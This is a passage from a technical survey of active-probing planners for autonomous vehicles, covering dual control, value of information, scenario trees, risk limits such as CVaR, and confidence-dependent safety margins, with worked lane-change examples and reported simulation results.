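Their car alternates between five seconds of passive observation and five seconds of probing. It starts with 30 equally likely values for the driver's desired speed or following distance. A safety term, whose weight the researchers again chose by trial, limits the probes. The simulated driver follows the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula for how drivers accelerate behind another vehicle. This is a somewhat harder test than Sadigh and colleagues' because the formula that generates the driver's behavior differs from the one the planner uses to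 interpret it.

In the first scenario, the driver followed the car at 20 metres per second but wanted to travel at 25. A driver who is held up acts much like one who is content with 20. After 50 seconds, the active car's most likely estimate of the desired speed was 23.6 metres per second, and the passive car's was 19.9. The researchers had programmed the car to help any driver who wanted to exceed 23 metres per second, by slowing down in front of them when the faster lane had a gap. The active car did so, and the driver's speed rose by 20%. The passive car never started the manoeuvre, because its estimate stayed below the cutoff.

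In the second scenario, both vehicles had to leave a lane that was ending, and the neighbouring lane was too tightly packed for the driver to enter. The car changed lanes first and then slowed to open a gap behind it. The right size for the gap depended on how much space the driver liked to keep, which the car had to estimate. After 70 seconds, the active estimate was 48 metres and the passive one was 109 metres. With the active estimate, total braking and acceleration was lower than with the passive one by 40% for the car, 14% for the driver and 38% for the surrounding traffic.

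Wang, Lyu and Dolan compare the active estimate of 48 metres with an average gap of 42 metres in recorded highway traffic at about that speed. A more direct comparison is with the settings of their simulated driver, which imply a desired gap of 32 metres when both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second. The active estimate was therefore about 50% too large, though far better than the passive one.

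The time it took is a greater limitation. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. A car that will follow the same driver for several minutes has time for that, but a car that has to merge before the end of a ramp does not. Each scenario also used a single set of driver parameters, so the percentages may not apply to other drivers.

### Separating the predictions

A planner can also do without the belief and choose actions that make different kinds of driver behave as differently as possible. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) describes one such method. It predicts where the vehicles would end up under each hypothesis about the driver, measures the distance between every pair of predictions, and maximizes the smallest distance. The paper also lists methods that try to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each observation.

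Separation is attractive because the planner needs only the predictions, not the belief that each reaction would produce. But *Pride and Prejudice* points out that the distance between pairs captures only part of the information gain. The distance doesn't depend on how likely the car thinks each hypothesis is, so the planner may keep trying to separate two kinds of driver after the car has all but ruled one out. The distance also has no natural limit, whereas the car can learn at most one bit about which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. Once the predictions barely overlap, pushing them further apart adds almost no information but still raises the separation score, so the planner is rewarded for a more extreme probe.

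All these measures need a prediction that changes with the car's plan, because otherwise the bonus is the same for every plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) shows this in a simulated merge. When the predictor accounted for the car's candidate actions, assertive movements steadily raised the predicted probability that a cooperative driver would yield. Without that input, the prediction stayed ambiguous throughout.

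That planner also works without the gradient. It simulates many randomly varied plans and combines them, giving more weight to those that score well, so it can use a learned predictor of traffic instead of a hand-written reward function for the driver. It completed the merge, while two of the comparison planners overestimated the chance that an approaching vehicle would yield and collided with it.

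### Bonuses and limits

The information bonus and the collision penalty are terms in the same sum, so a large enough bonus can outweigh the penalty. Chinchali, Livingston and colleagues (2018) object in *Multi-objective optimal control for proactive decision making with temporal logic models* that the 2016 method places no safety constraints on the choice of probes. Their planner also trades information against the effort of obtaining it, but its plans must satisfy separate safety rules.

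Chinchali and colleagues write both these rules and their descriptions of drivers in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Each hypothesis about a driver is a set of requests and responses, such as "whenever the car accelerates alongside, this driver slows within a few seconds". The car makes a request and checks which hypothesis fits the response. This reduces many possible trajectories to a short list of rules, which the researchers fit to recorded traffic. They also plan for the worst case, in which the other person would rather not reveal their intentions.

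Safety rules limit what the car may do to get information, but they don't determine whether the information is worth having. Suppose that in the lane-change example a slow truck is directly in front of the other driver, so the car can't merge ahead and will merge behind whether or not the driver is paying attention. A nudge would still bring 0.40 bits of information about the driver's attention, and with λ at 1, the planner would give up 0.2 units of comfort and distance to get them, even though they can't affect its decision.

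## Letting the planner work out what information is worth

With the slow truck in the way, a planner can calculate what the car would do after each possible reaction to a nudge. If the car would merge behind every time, the nudge has no benefit. Hu and Fisac's planner is based on this calculation, so it needs neither an information bonus nor a λ.

The method starts from the POMDP recursion, in which an action's score includes the value of the next situation x′ and the next belief b′. The recursion runs for a fixed number of steps and ends with a value that depends only on where the vehicles are and how they are moving. Greater certainty about the driver therefore raises an action's score only if it leads to a better action later, so the optimal policy probes the driver only as much as doing so improves the driving.

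Control theorists call the influence of actions on later uncertainty the *dual effect*. In Hu and Fisac's definition, an action has this effect if it has some chance of changing the entropy of a discrete hidden state, such as attentive or distracted, or the variance (or a higher moment) of a continuous one. This definition is broad enough to include actions that make the car less certain and nudges that a passive car makes by accident. The planners differ in whether their predictions include the effect. A planner that sets b′ = b in the recursion predicts that the car will be as uncertain at the end of the plan as at the start, so information can't raise the score of any action.

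### What a nudge is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in task reward from deciding after an observation instead of before it. If m is the choice between merging ahead and behind, and R(m) is its reward, the value of information is

Σ P(h) max over m of E[ R(m) | h ] − max over m of E[ R(m) ].

In the lane-change example, the second term is 2, the reward for merging behind. After a nudge, the driver slows with probability 0.55, and merging ahead then has an expected reward of 4.55. If the driver doesn't slow, the car merges behind for 2. The average is 0.55 × 4.55 + 0.45 × 2 = 3.4, so the information is worth 1.4 units. The nudge reduces the reward by 0.2, which is less than the information is worth, so the car nudges. If the car could learn the driver's state for certain, its average reward would be 6. Perfect information would therefore be worth 4 units, and one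 nudge provides about a third of that.

If merging behind has a reward of 5 instead of 2, perhaps because there is a large gap behind the driver, merging ahead is better only when the belief in "attentive" is above 0.83. A nudge raises that belief to 0.82 at most, so the car merges behind however the driver responds. Because the information can't change the car's choice, it has no value, and a planner like Hu and Fisac's keeps its lane. But the nudge still provides 0.40 bits, so a planner with λ above 0.51 nudges anyway.

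The table compares the scores that four methods give to the car's first decision. The method with a bonus uses a λ of 1 and otherwise holds the belief fixed.

| Method | Nudge, if merging behind pays 2 | Keep lane, if merging behind pays 2 | Nudge, if merging behind pays 5 | Keep lane, if merging behind pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief held fixed | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| QMDP | 5.8 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
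| Belief held fixed, plus a bonus | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Belief updated in the plan | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Only the last method nudges when nudging is worthwhile and keeps the lane when it isn't. The same 0.40 bits are worth 3.5 units of task reward per bit when merging behind earns a reward of 2, and nothing when it earns 5, so no fixed λ can match both. An engineer could adjust λ for each gap in traffic, but would first have to calculate the value of information.

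*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) applies the same rule to questions a car asks its own driver. A question is worth asking only if its expected benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. The planner should also decide in advance what the car will do if the answer is ambiguous or never comes.

### From the recursion to a scenario tree

Nobody can solve the recursion for real traffic, so Hu and Fisac approximate it. They treat the driver's action as a weighted mixture of simpler policies, such as focused and distracted driving, where the weights are continuous hidden states. A separate hidden state, the mode, is discrete and represents, for example, which lane the driver prefers.

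Under the noisily rational model, the distribution of a driver's actions can have almost any shape. Hu and Fisac replace it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the driver's best response. The variance is one divided by the curvature of the driver's reward at that point, so the curve is narrow if the driver would lose a lot of reward by deviating. For the invented reward used earlier, R = −½kh² − ½c(a − h)², the curvature is k + c and the Gaussian is exact. With k = 1, the variance is 0.2 for the driver with c = 4 and 0.8 for the one with c = 0.25. The approximation works less well if a driver has two good responses, such as speeding up and dropping back, because a Gaussian has only one peak.

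With Gaussians, the planner can also predict its future belief by formula. Suppose there is a single weight θ, and the driver's action is θu(a) plus noise with variance s². If the belief about θ now has variance v, then after one observation it has variance v′, where

1/v′ = 1/v + u(a)²/s².

The car's action a appears on the right side of the formula, so the planner can calculate how much uncertainty each action would remove. With v and s² both equal to 1, an action with u(a) = 0.1 leaves the variance at 0.99, while one with u(a) = 1 halves it. In the full model the noise also depends on θ, so the formula would not hold as it stands. Hu and Fisac therefore plug in an estimate of θ, for example from the previous round of planning. They update the probabilities of the modes with Bayes' rule.

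The planner still has to average over what the driver might do, which it does with a *scenario tree*. The root is the current situation and belief. Each branch represents one sampled combination of mode, weights and noise, and leads to a node with its own physical situation, belief and probability. The planner chooses a separate command for the car at every node, so later commands can depend on what the car has observed. For example, the car can merge ahead of the driver on a branch where they slowed and behind on one where they didn't. The planner adds up the task reward at all the nodes, weighted by their probabilities, and adjusts the commands to improve the total.

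Hu and Fisac draw the random samples in advance, then shift and stretch them to fit the predicted belief and driver at each node. When the optimizer tries a larger nudge, the branches move and their probabilities change. In SHARP, the passive planner of Hu and colleagues, the tree's samples did not respond to the car's plan.

To limit the tree's exponential growth, Hu and Fisac let it branch for only a few steps and then extend each branch without further splits. Their example has two branching steps followed by four *exploitation steps*. During the exploitation steps, the planner freezes the belief, except for any drift the model assumes in the hidden state. The car can still act differently on different branches, so the rest of the plan can use what the driver's early reactions revealed.

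Hu and Fisac prove that the resulting policy has the dual effect. The definition of that effect is weak, so the proof doesn't show that the car probes by the right amount. The argument for optimal probing applies to the exact recursion, and the tree probes optimally only to the extent that its few samples and steps represent the future well.

### The planner in simulated traffic

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with three passive ones that used the same task cost and inferred the driver's state in the same way. The first used a scenario tree but did not learn from the driver's reactions along it. The second treated its best estimate of the driver as correct. The third modeled the interaction as a game, inferred which equilibrium the driver was following, and followed the same one. They also tested a planner with an information bonus, which had a low collision rate but consistently worse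 driving costs than their own.

The main test was overtaking on a highway, where the car could not observe how distracted the human driver was or which lane they preferred. Hu and Fisac tested each planner at several settings, from cautious to bold, with 100 trials per setting. Their planner achieved a better trade-off between collisions and driving cost than the passive planners, and collided in fewer than 15% of trials even at its boldest setting.

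In one trial, the driver's preference switched from the right lane to the left after six seconds. The car had approached along the centre of the road, which prompted an informative reaction and made a collision easier to avoid. It then turned sharply right and missed the other vehicle, while the cars with passive planners collided. In another trial, the car overtook within six seconds. With the equilibrium planner, it was still behind after ten seconds because it had not tested whether the driver would make room.

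Another simulation used an intersection without signals. The human driver might ignore the car, expect the worst from it, expect the best from it, or expect a game-theoretic equilibrium. The planner began by giving each type of driver a probability of 0.25. It quickly identified the driver's actual type and avoided a collision in all four trials shown.

These tests penalized collisions instead of strictly forbidding them, and a collision rate anywhere near 15% would be unacceptable on a road. The tests also simulated drivers with the same game-solving method that the planner uses to predict them. The results therefore show that the approximation works when the driver model is roughly right, but not how well it works when a driver behaves differently.

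### Probing with a shield

A nudge brings the car closer to the other vehicle, which can trigger a shield's emergency manoeuvre. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) adds a shield to the implicit planner and includes the shield's interventions in the plan. SHARP did this too, but it assumed that drivers ignore the car. The 2023 planner predicts how drivers will respond to its probes, so it can identify probes that would probably trigger the shield.

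The same principle covers overrides, because an override is another loss of task reward. Suppose that, in the original lane-change example, one nudge in ten triggered an emergency manoeuvre with a penalty of 15. The expected loss of 1.5 would outweigh the net benefit of 1.2, so the car would keep its lane.

Hu, Isele and colleagues demonstrated the combination with tenth-scale cars, programming the other car to make way once the first came close enough. They ran one trial with each of four designs. Without a shield, there was no guarantee that the car would avoid a collision. With a shield but no probing, the car was too cautious to overtake. With probing but no allowance for the shield, it overtook aggressively and set off emergency overrides. With the full planner, it overtook without driving aggressively or setting off overrides. Four trials with a car that was certain to cooperate illustrate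 the conflict between probing and shielding, but they can't show how often it would matter.

*DualShield* (2026) also uses one safety calculation both to guide the planner away from dangerous plans and to override it in an emergency. It performed well in simulation, but it depends on safety values that engineers compute in advance, which limits how well it generalizes to new situations.

### Searching over intentions

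Many researchers tackle the same recursion with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It usually needs a short list of actions to choose from. Hu, Isele and colleagues cite a recent version that handles continuous positions and observations, but say that continuous actions, such as steering angles, remain an open problem for it.

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, write down the recursion over beliefs for a driver who is either aggressive or conservative. To make it tractable, they hold the belief fixed and add a bonus equal to a weight β times the expected total change in the belief's probabilities. In the lane-change example, this expected change is 0.70 for a nudge and 0.05 for keeping the lane. Any β above about 0.31 therefore makes the car nudge, even when the reward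 for merging behind is 5.

Chen and colleagues' bonus has a better theoretical basis than most, though. They prove that with a large enough β, the policy is close to optimal on all but a limited number of steps, which partly answers the complaint that bonuses are arbitrary. But the β in the proof grows with the square of the number of physical situations, and the proof could easily allow more poor steps than there are in a lane change. In their simulations, they tried a wide range of β values and kept the one that worked best.

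The researchers learned the driver model from ten people in a driving simulator, who each drove eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively while an experimenter controlled the other car. They then ran 200 simulations in each of six scenarios with drivers generated by this model. In the three scenarios where the car had enough room to probe safely, it reached its goal sooner when it probed than under a policy without the bonus, and fewer than 2% of runs included a near-miss, defined as the cars being less than one second from a collision at their current speeds.

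In the other three scenarios, the car probed the driver even though it started close to them and at high speed. At the intersection, the near-miss rate exceeded 35%, the benchmark Chen and colleagues use for daily traffic. They reduced near-misses by shrinking the bonus for actions that a careful human expert had rarely taken in the same situation.

Chen and colleagues warn that even an exact POMDP solution could probe too aggressively, because the model doesn't include the driver's unwillingness to be tested. Hu and Fisac's planner has the same limitation. If its task reward leaves out the alarm a nudge causes, the planner applies no penalty for alarming the driver. Hu and Fisac acknowledge that they focus on the robot's own performance and suggest extending the method to account for other people's interests.

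### Computing the answer in time

Hu and Fisac's planner took an average of 0.478 seconds to plan each step with one other person and 4.03 seconds with three, although each step lasted only 0.2 seconds. The tree without learning took 0.184 and 1.37 seconds for the same two cases. Predicting the belief more than doubled the computing time, and adding people increased it much further. A planner that used an information bonus instead of the implicit method in the same kind of tree was no faster, taking 0.481 and 4.17 seconds.

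One solution is to use the computationally demanding planner only when it is needed. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, rank five planners by how much interaction they model, from one that prepares for the worst case to an implicit dual planner. A neural network selects one of them based on the traffic. Strong interactions are rare, so a basic planner can handle most driving, and Qi and colleagues report that switching reduced the computational load while improving overall performance. However, switching doesn't reduce the computation needed in the hardest situations, which are the ones in which the car would probe.

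Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to speed up those cases in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*. On a road with several lanes, the planner has to make continuous choices as well as yes-or-no ones: whether to change lanes, and whether to pass each vehicle in front, behind or on either side. In their three-lane highway test, the planner considered up to five nearby vehicles, and the tree contained 31 nodes and 819 integer variables. They trained a neural network on 1,000 solved examples to predict the best choices. When the network assigns a prediction at least 95% probability, the planner fixes that choice and solves for the rest.

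The network fixed 76.3% of the choices, and 99.95% of the fixed ones matched the optimal solution. This made planning 2.5 times faster on average and up to ten times faster in the hardest cases. The full problem took 0.4 to 3 seconds to solve, and the reduced one usually took 0.3 to 0.65. That is still longer than the 0.2-second step, so the planner doesn't yet run in real time.

In one highway run, the network left open whether to change lanes, and the car edged towards the neighbouring lane. The driver there accelerated to close the gap. The car inferred that the driver was aggressive, let them pass, and then changed lanes. In a roundabout, the car left at its exit if the other driver yielded and otherwise drove another lap. As in Hu and Fisac's tests, the planner's model of the drivers was accurate, because they followed the same formulas that the planner used to predict them.

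*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that runs in real time because it doesn't build a tree of possible reactions. The planner represents its belief about the human driver as a set of sampled drivers with different weights. For each candidate plan, it predicts what would happen with each sampled driver, averages the predictions, and updates the weights as if the car had observed the average. Each plan then needs only one predicted sequence of beliefs, instead of one for every possible reaction.

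This shortcut leaves out part of the value of information. Each candidate plan is a single sequence of commands, so it can't have the car merge ahead if the driver slows and behind if they don't. The 1.4 units in the lane-change example come entirely from that choice. The planner still has the dual effect, because the predicted belief depends on the car's actions, but it approximates the value of information more loosely than a scenario tree does.

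The planner searches for good plans using *diffusion*. It keeps several distinct plans from the previous round, such as merging in front of different vehicles, and adds random noise to them. It then removes the noise in a few steps that move the plans towards better scores. Because it starts from earlier plans, it needs few enough steps to replan ten times a second on a small onboard computer.

Knaup and colleagues tested it with small-scale cars on a merge lane about 15 metres long, where the gaps between the other cars were too small to enter. In each trial, one of two traffic cars was "friendly", meaning that a human operator would open a gap if the merging car tried to enter in front of it. Each planner had 12 trials.

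| Planner | Successful merges | Average distance before merging | Average closest distance to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 58% | 10.5 m | 0.53 m |
| Dual control, earlier solver | 100% | 7.1 m | 0.52 m |
| Dual control, diffusion solver | 100% | 4.3 m | 0.53 m |

The average for the passive planner counts each failed merge as 15 metres. The improvement from the first row to the second comes from predicting the belief, and the improvement from the second to the third comes from the better solver. Neither change brought the car closer to traffic, although average acceleration rose from 0.04 to 0.07 metres per second squared. The test favored probing, because a friendly car always opened a gap when the merging car tried to enter and kept it closed otherwise.

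### Information that pays late

Scenario trees have to be short, so they can undervalue information that becomes useful only after several reactions. Zhu and colleagues' tree branches for two steps, or between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, within a plan of about a second and a half. A driver who takes a second to react would do nothing informative before the branching ends. The modeled drivers respond almost at once, so the planner can still assign value to probing them, but its plan may rely on evidence arriving sooner than a real driver would provide it.

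Suppose that in the lane-change example, merging behind has a reward of 5, the car has time for a second nudge, and the two reactions are independent for a given kind of driver. If the driver slows both times, the car's belief that the driver is attentive reaches 0.95, and merging ahead has an expected reward of 8.6. The car could nudge once, nudge again only if the driver slowed, and merge ahead only if the driver slowed twice. Its average reward would be 6.2 after subtracting the losses from nudging, compared with 5 for merging behind without a nudge.

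A planner whose tree includes only one reaction can't find this plan. It scores the first nudge at 4.8 and rejects it. Replanning doesn't help, because the car still hasn't learned anything when it repeats the calculation. A planner with a λ of 1 would make the first nudge for the information alone, then make the second if the driver slowed, and so get the 6.2. The bonus is therefore a useful substitute for planning further ahead when there is time for two nudges, although it wastes effort when there is time for only one.

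*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* describes a slower interaction. The first probe increased the planner's belief that the driver was aggressive. The driver yielded only after further probing, and the belief shifted towards "cooperative". A planner that considered only the first reaction could have stopped probing too soon.

The exploitation steps partly address this objection. They let the car use early information at any later point in the plan, so a short tree can account for a benefit that arrives well after the reaction that enabled it. In a ramp-merging simulation by Zhu and colleagues, two branching steps were enough to make the car accelerate 0.8 seconds into the run to test the other driver. The driver yielded, and the car merged ahead without braking. The tree does not account for benefits that depend on a series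 of reactions or that come after the plan ends.

Hu and Fisac's formula allows a correction, because the score at the end of each branch can depend on the car's belief as well as the physical situation. A designer could use this score to estimate what the car's knowledge would be worth later. SHARP uses QMDP values at the ends of its tree, but these would not fix the two-nudge example because they treat the remaining uncertainty as if it were already resolved.

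## Limiting probing by risk and confidence

In the lane-change example, the car merges ahead whenever the driver slows after a nudge because merging has the higher average reward, even though some of those drivers are distracted. A shield might block the worst of these merges, but the car still plans by average reward, so enough good outcomes can outweigh a rare bad one. Risk-limited probing puts a separate limit on the worst outcomes, including any the probe causes. In recent versions, the limit is stricter while the car is unsure about the driver.

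### The average of the worst cases

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be satisfied with a car that doesn't crash on average. Planning for the worst possible outcome doesn't work either, because a car that had to rule out every crash would never drive. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods between these two approaches. A widely used one is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction α of cases. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst case.

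Suppose α is 0.05 and the driver has just slowed after a nudge. There is still an 18% chance that the driver is distracted, so the worst 5% of outcomes from merging ahead all have a reward of −20, and CVaR is −20. Merging behind always has a reward of 2, so a car that maximized CVaR would merge behind unless its belief that the driver is attentive was above 0.987. At that point, the worst 5% is made up of 1.3% with a reward of −20 and 3.7% with a reward of 10, which average 2. If the driver's reactions were independent, the belief would get that high only after the driver slowed for three nudges in a row.

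A simpler limit, the *chance constraint*, caps the probability of a bad event. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but it ignores how bad an outcome is. In one of their examples, a robot chooses between two controllers. The first has costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, with the same probabilities. A robot that considers only the lowest cost it will exceed at most 30% of the time compares 2 with 1.99 and picks the second controller. The CVaR of the worst 30% is 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

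A plan that meets a risk limit before the nudge can violate it when the car replans afterward. Suppose the car's CVaR over the worst quarter of cases must stay above −10. Before the nudge, the plan to merge ahead if the driver slows puts the car in front of a distracted driver only 10% of the time and has a CVaR of −6.8, which meets the limit. Once the driver has slowed, merging ahead has an 18% chance of putting the car in front of a distracted driver and a CVaR of −11.8, so the car has to merge behind. The limit prevents the car from using what it learned from the test, even though the driver reacted favorably.

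Majumdar and Pavone describe the opposite conflict, in which a robot initially rejects a plan that it would accept in every situation that could follow. They recommend assessing risk one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the plan. In the lane change, this method gives the plan a CVaR of −11.8 from the start, so the car never makes the pointless nudge.

### A limit on the nudge

The original example counts the nudge as a loss of 0.2 units. Suppose the nudge also leads to contact 1% of the time when the driver is distracted, and never when the driver is attentive. Suppose too that the car may not take any action with more than a 0.2% chance of contact. If the car considers the two states equally likely, the nudge has a 0.5% chance of contact, so the car can't use it, however much it would reveal. The car can use the nudge only when it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to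 the driver being attentive.

The car may still be able to use the gentler nudge described earlier, after which an attentive driver slows with probability 0.45 and a distracted one with probability 0.05. If this nudge leads to contact 0.3% of the time when the driver is distracted, the chance of contact at even odds is 0.15%, which is within the limit. The nudge provides 0.17 bits of information, compared with 0.40 for the full nudge. But distracted drivers rarely slow in response, so if the driver does slow, the car's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.9, and merging ahead has an expected reward of 7. The average reward is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.25 before any loss of comfort, compared with 3.4 for the full nudge. The limit therefore removes more than half of the information but only about a tenth of its value.

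The limit also stops the car from repeating a test indefinitely. If the driver doesn't slow, the car's belief that the driver is attentive falls to 0.37, and a second gentle nudge has a 0.19% chance of contact, which is just within the limit. If the driver doesn't slow for that one either, the belief falls to 0.25, a third nudge would have a 0.22% chance of contact, and the car has to stop testing. The two nudges together still carry a 0.29% chance of contact, because the limit applies to each action and not to the whole encounter. The human driver shares that risk without having agreed to the test.

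### A fixed cap on tail risk

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, from February 2026, describes a planner that caps CVaR at a fixed level. Its belief covers three intents (aggressive, neutral and cooperative) and several ways of carrying out each. For every combination, the planner simulates 100 futures and requires the average cost of the worst five to stay below a threshold. Within that cap, it looks for commands that should reduce the entropy of the belief. It also uses covariance steering to move the mean and spread of the car's predicted motion towards a target that engineers chose in advance as safe and cooperative.

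The planner computes a command for each combination that is still plausible, then averages the commands, weighting each by the probability of its combination. Averaging weakens the cap, because each command meets it for one kind of driver but the average may not meet it for any. If the safe choice is to speed up beside a cooperative driver and brake beside an aggressive one, the average could keep the car beside the other driver.

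In 500 simulated merges, this planner succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% for the best of three other planners and 82% for the 2023 probing planner of Wang, Lyu and Dolan. It took 2.0 seconds to merge, while the fastest of the others took 4.7. At an intersection without signals, it succeeded in 94% of 500 runs, compared with 88% for the next best planner. It also drove closer to other vehicles, leaving an average gap of 7.6 metres in the merges, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 metres for the others. According to the paper, this is deliberate, since the planner gives up space only when the tail risk is acceptable.

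The simulated drivers reacted deterministically to every probe, which makes probing look more informative than it would be with real people. Even with these drivers, the planner failed in some dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room for a useful probe, misjudged aggressive drivers, and sometimes crashed.

### Margins that depend on confidence

A fixed threshold stays the same however long the car has watched the driver. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built a safety monitor whose margin changes as the car observes the driver. Like a shield, it overrides the planner near danger, but it guards only against driver actions that are reasonably likely under its model. If the driver behaves as the model predicts, the monitor rules out more of the driver's possible actions and lets the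 car come closer. If the driver's behavior fits the model poorly, the monitor treats the driver as increasingly random, until it guards against everything their vehicle could physically do.

In a simulated roundabout with drivers who followed the model, this reduced the override rate from 23.3% to 4.7%. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant, the rate hardly changed (42.1% against 41.7%), because the monitor had returned to worst-case assumptions. The car never collided in either test. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence check and trusted the model completely, the car collided with the distracted driver 25% of the time.

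That monitor uses only what the car has already learned. *Deception Game* (2023) argues that safety methods should also anticipate what the car will learn during the encounter, since a car that expects to know more soon can keep smaller safety margins now. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, reports a test of this idea with a simulated pedestrian that had learned to cause collisions. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that did not use the car's belief, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

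### One score for probing and safety

Wang and colleagues use a single measure of confidence to control both the incentive to probe and the safety margin. This measure, *clarity*, comes from Agrawal and Panagou (2023), in *Sensor-based Planning and Control for Robotic Systems*, who devised it for robots that gather data, such as a boat mapping the temperature of the ocean. Wang and colleagues describe the driver's trait, such as aggressiveness, by a single number θ and assume that the car's belief about it is a bell curve. If v is the variance of that belief, clarity is

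q = 1/(1 + v).

Clarity (q) is close to 0 when the car's estimate of θ is very uncertain and reaches 1 when the estimate has no uncertainty. A variance of 4 gives a clarity of 0.2, a variance of 1 gives 0.5, and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.8. Wang and colleagues call 1 − q the *residual ambiguity*.

Clarity rises more slowly as the car learns more. In Agrawal and Panagou's example of a drone measuring the ocean, clarity rises by about 50% between 10 and 20 seconds, but by less than 3% between 160 and 320 seconds. They also note that clarity depends on the scale used for the trait. If an engineer halves the numbers used to describe aggressiveness, a variance of 1 becomes 0.25 and clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the car has learned nothing. The weight given to clarity therefore has to suit that scale.

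The planner predicts how clarity will change along each candidate plan, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating a bell-shaped belief. It then minimizes

J + λ × (average of 1 − q over the plan),

where J is the cost of the driving itself, including a price for breaking the safety margin. The second term penalizes low clarity and fades as the belief sharpens, so the car shifts from probing to driving without a separate rule for when to stop.

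The safety margin depends on the predicted distance to a collision, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a bell curve, the CVaR of the worst 5% of distances is μ − 2.06σ. The planner asks for

μ − 2.06σ ≥ d + κv,

where d is a basic margin and κ determines how much is added for uncertainty about the driver. As an invented example, let d and σ be 0.5 metres and κ be 1 metre per unit of variance. The mean distance must then be at least 2.5 metres when v is 1 (a clarity of 0.5), but only 1.6 metres when v is 0.1 (a clarity of 0.91). The added margin depends only on how certain the car is. It also shrinks when the car becomes sure that the driver is aggressive, and the planner then relies on its prediction of that driver's movements to keep the two vehicles apart.

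Another rule limits how quickly the car may use up its spare margin s, the amount by which the left side of the inequality exceeds the right. At the next step, the planner requires

s′ ≥ (1 − γ)s − ζ,

where γ is a fraction that rises with clarity and ζ is the violation that the planner pays for. With 2 metres to spare, the car may lose 0.2 metres per step when γ is 0.1, and 0.6 metres when γ is 0.3. But the rule works the wrong way round once s is negative. If the margin is 1 metre short, a γ of 0.1 requires the car to recover only 0.1 metres by the next step, while a γ of 0.3 requires 0.3. The less certain car is therefore allowed to recover more slowly.

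Like Knaup and colleagues' planner, this one treats each plan as a single sequence of commands, so it misses much of the value of information that a scenario tree captures. The λ term partly makes up for this, but like any fixed bonus, it also rewards information that can't affect the car's decision. Clarity has some value in this planner even if λ is zero, because if the car learns about the driver early in a plan, it may pass closer later.

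### How much probing can cost

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on what the car gives up for information. Compare the plan it chooses with the one that would minimize J alone. The chosen plan can have a higher J only if it reduces the ambiguity penalty by enough to compensate. The average ambiguity over a plan can't be less than zero, and if observations never make the car less certain, it can't be more than the current 1 − q. Therefore

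extra cost ≤ λ(1 − q) + ε,

where ε allows for a solver that doesn't quite find the best plan. If λ is 2, the extra cost is at most 1 when clarity is 0.5 and at most 0.2 when it is 0.9, plus ε.

This only partly protects the other driver. The limit applies separately each time the car replans, so the losses can add up over an encounter. J also includes the penalty for breaking the safety margin, so the planner may use the whole allowance to get closer to the other vehicle. The same argument also works with entropy in place of clarity. A planner that averages over the driver's reactions and values information at λ per bit never gives up more than λ times its current entropy, apart from solver error.

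A second theorem compares the car with one that knows θ. Over a long interaction, the average difference between their costs per step approaches zero if the average ambiguity and solver error also approach zero. But a merge lasts only about six seconds, and in Wang and colleagues' simulations the average ambiguity during merges was still 0.16.

### Confident but wrong

Like Sadigh and colleagues' planner, the proofs assume that θ stays fixed during the encounter, so they don't cover a driver whose θ changes in response to the test. They also require a cost function that changes smoothly with the belief, and safety constraints that the planner can always violate for a penalty. Because the constraints can be violated, the risk limit doesn't guarantee that the car will keep its distance.

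The most important assumption is that the belief is calibrated, meaning that the average squared error in the estimate of θ is no larger than the variance v. If the car is overconfident, it both stops probing and reduces its safety margin. The Kalman filter's variance is a poor indicator of overconfidence because it depends mainly on which observations the car makes and hardly at all on their values. Clarity can therefore rise even while the driver does something that no value of θ explains. Tian and colleagues' monitor would widen the margin in that situation.

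Hu measured the harm from a mistaken belief in 20,000 simulated encounters with the hostile pedestrian. In 475 of them, the pedestrian did something that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely, compared with only 0.5% of the rest. The pedestrian had learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to evenly split, so such mistakes should be rarer with ordinary road users. But they are dangerous enough when they do happen to be a serious problem for any method that narrows its margins as the car becomes more confident.

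Hu's remedy is a classifier that predicts where the car's inference will fail. When it predicts a failure, the car hands control to a person or to a more cautious filter. Among the remaining situations, 107 of 20,000 encounters ended unsafely, compared with 438 before. The car's inference had still failed in 101 of those 107.

### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues compared their planner with four others in 5,000 simulated encounters, each with one other vehicle. They tested each planner 500 times in a lane merge and 500 times at an intersection without signals.

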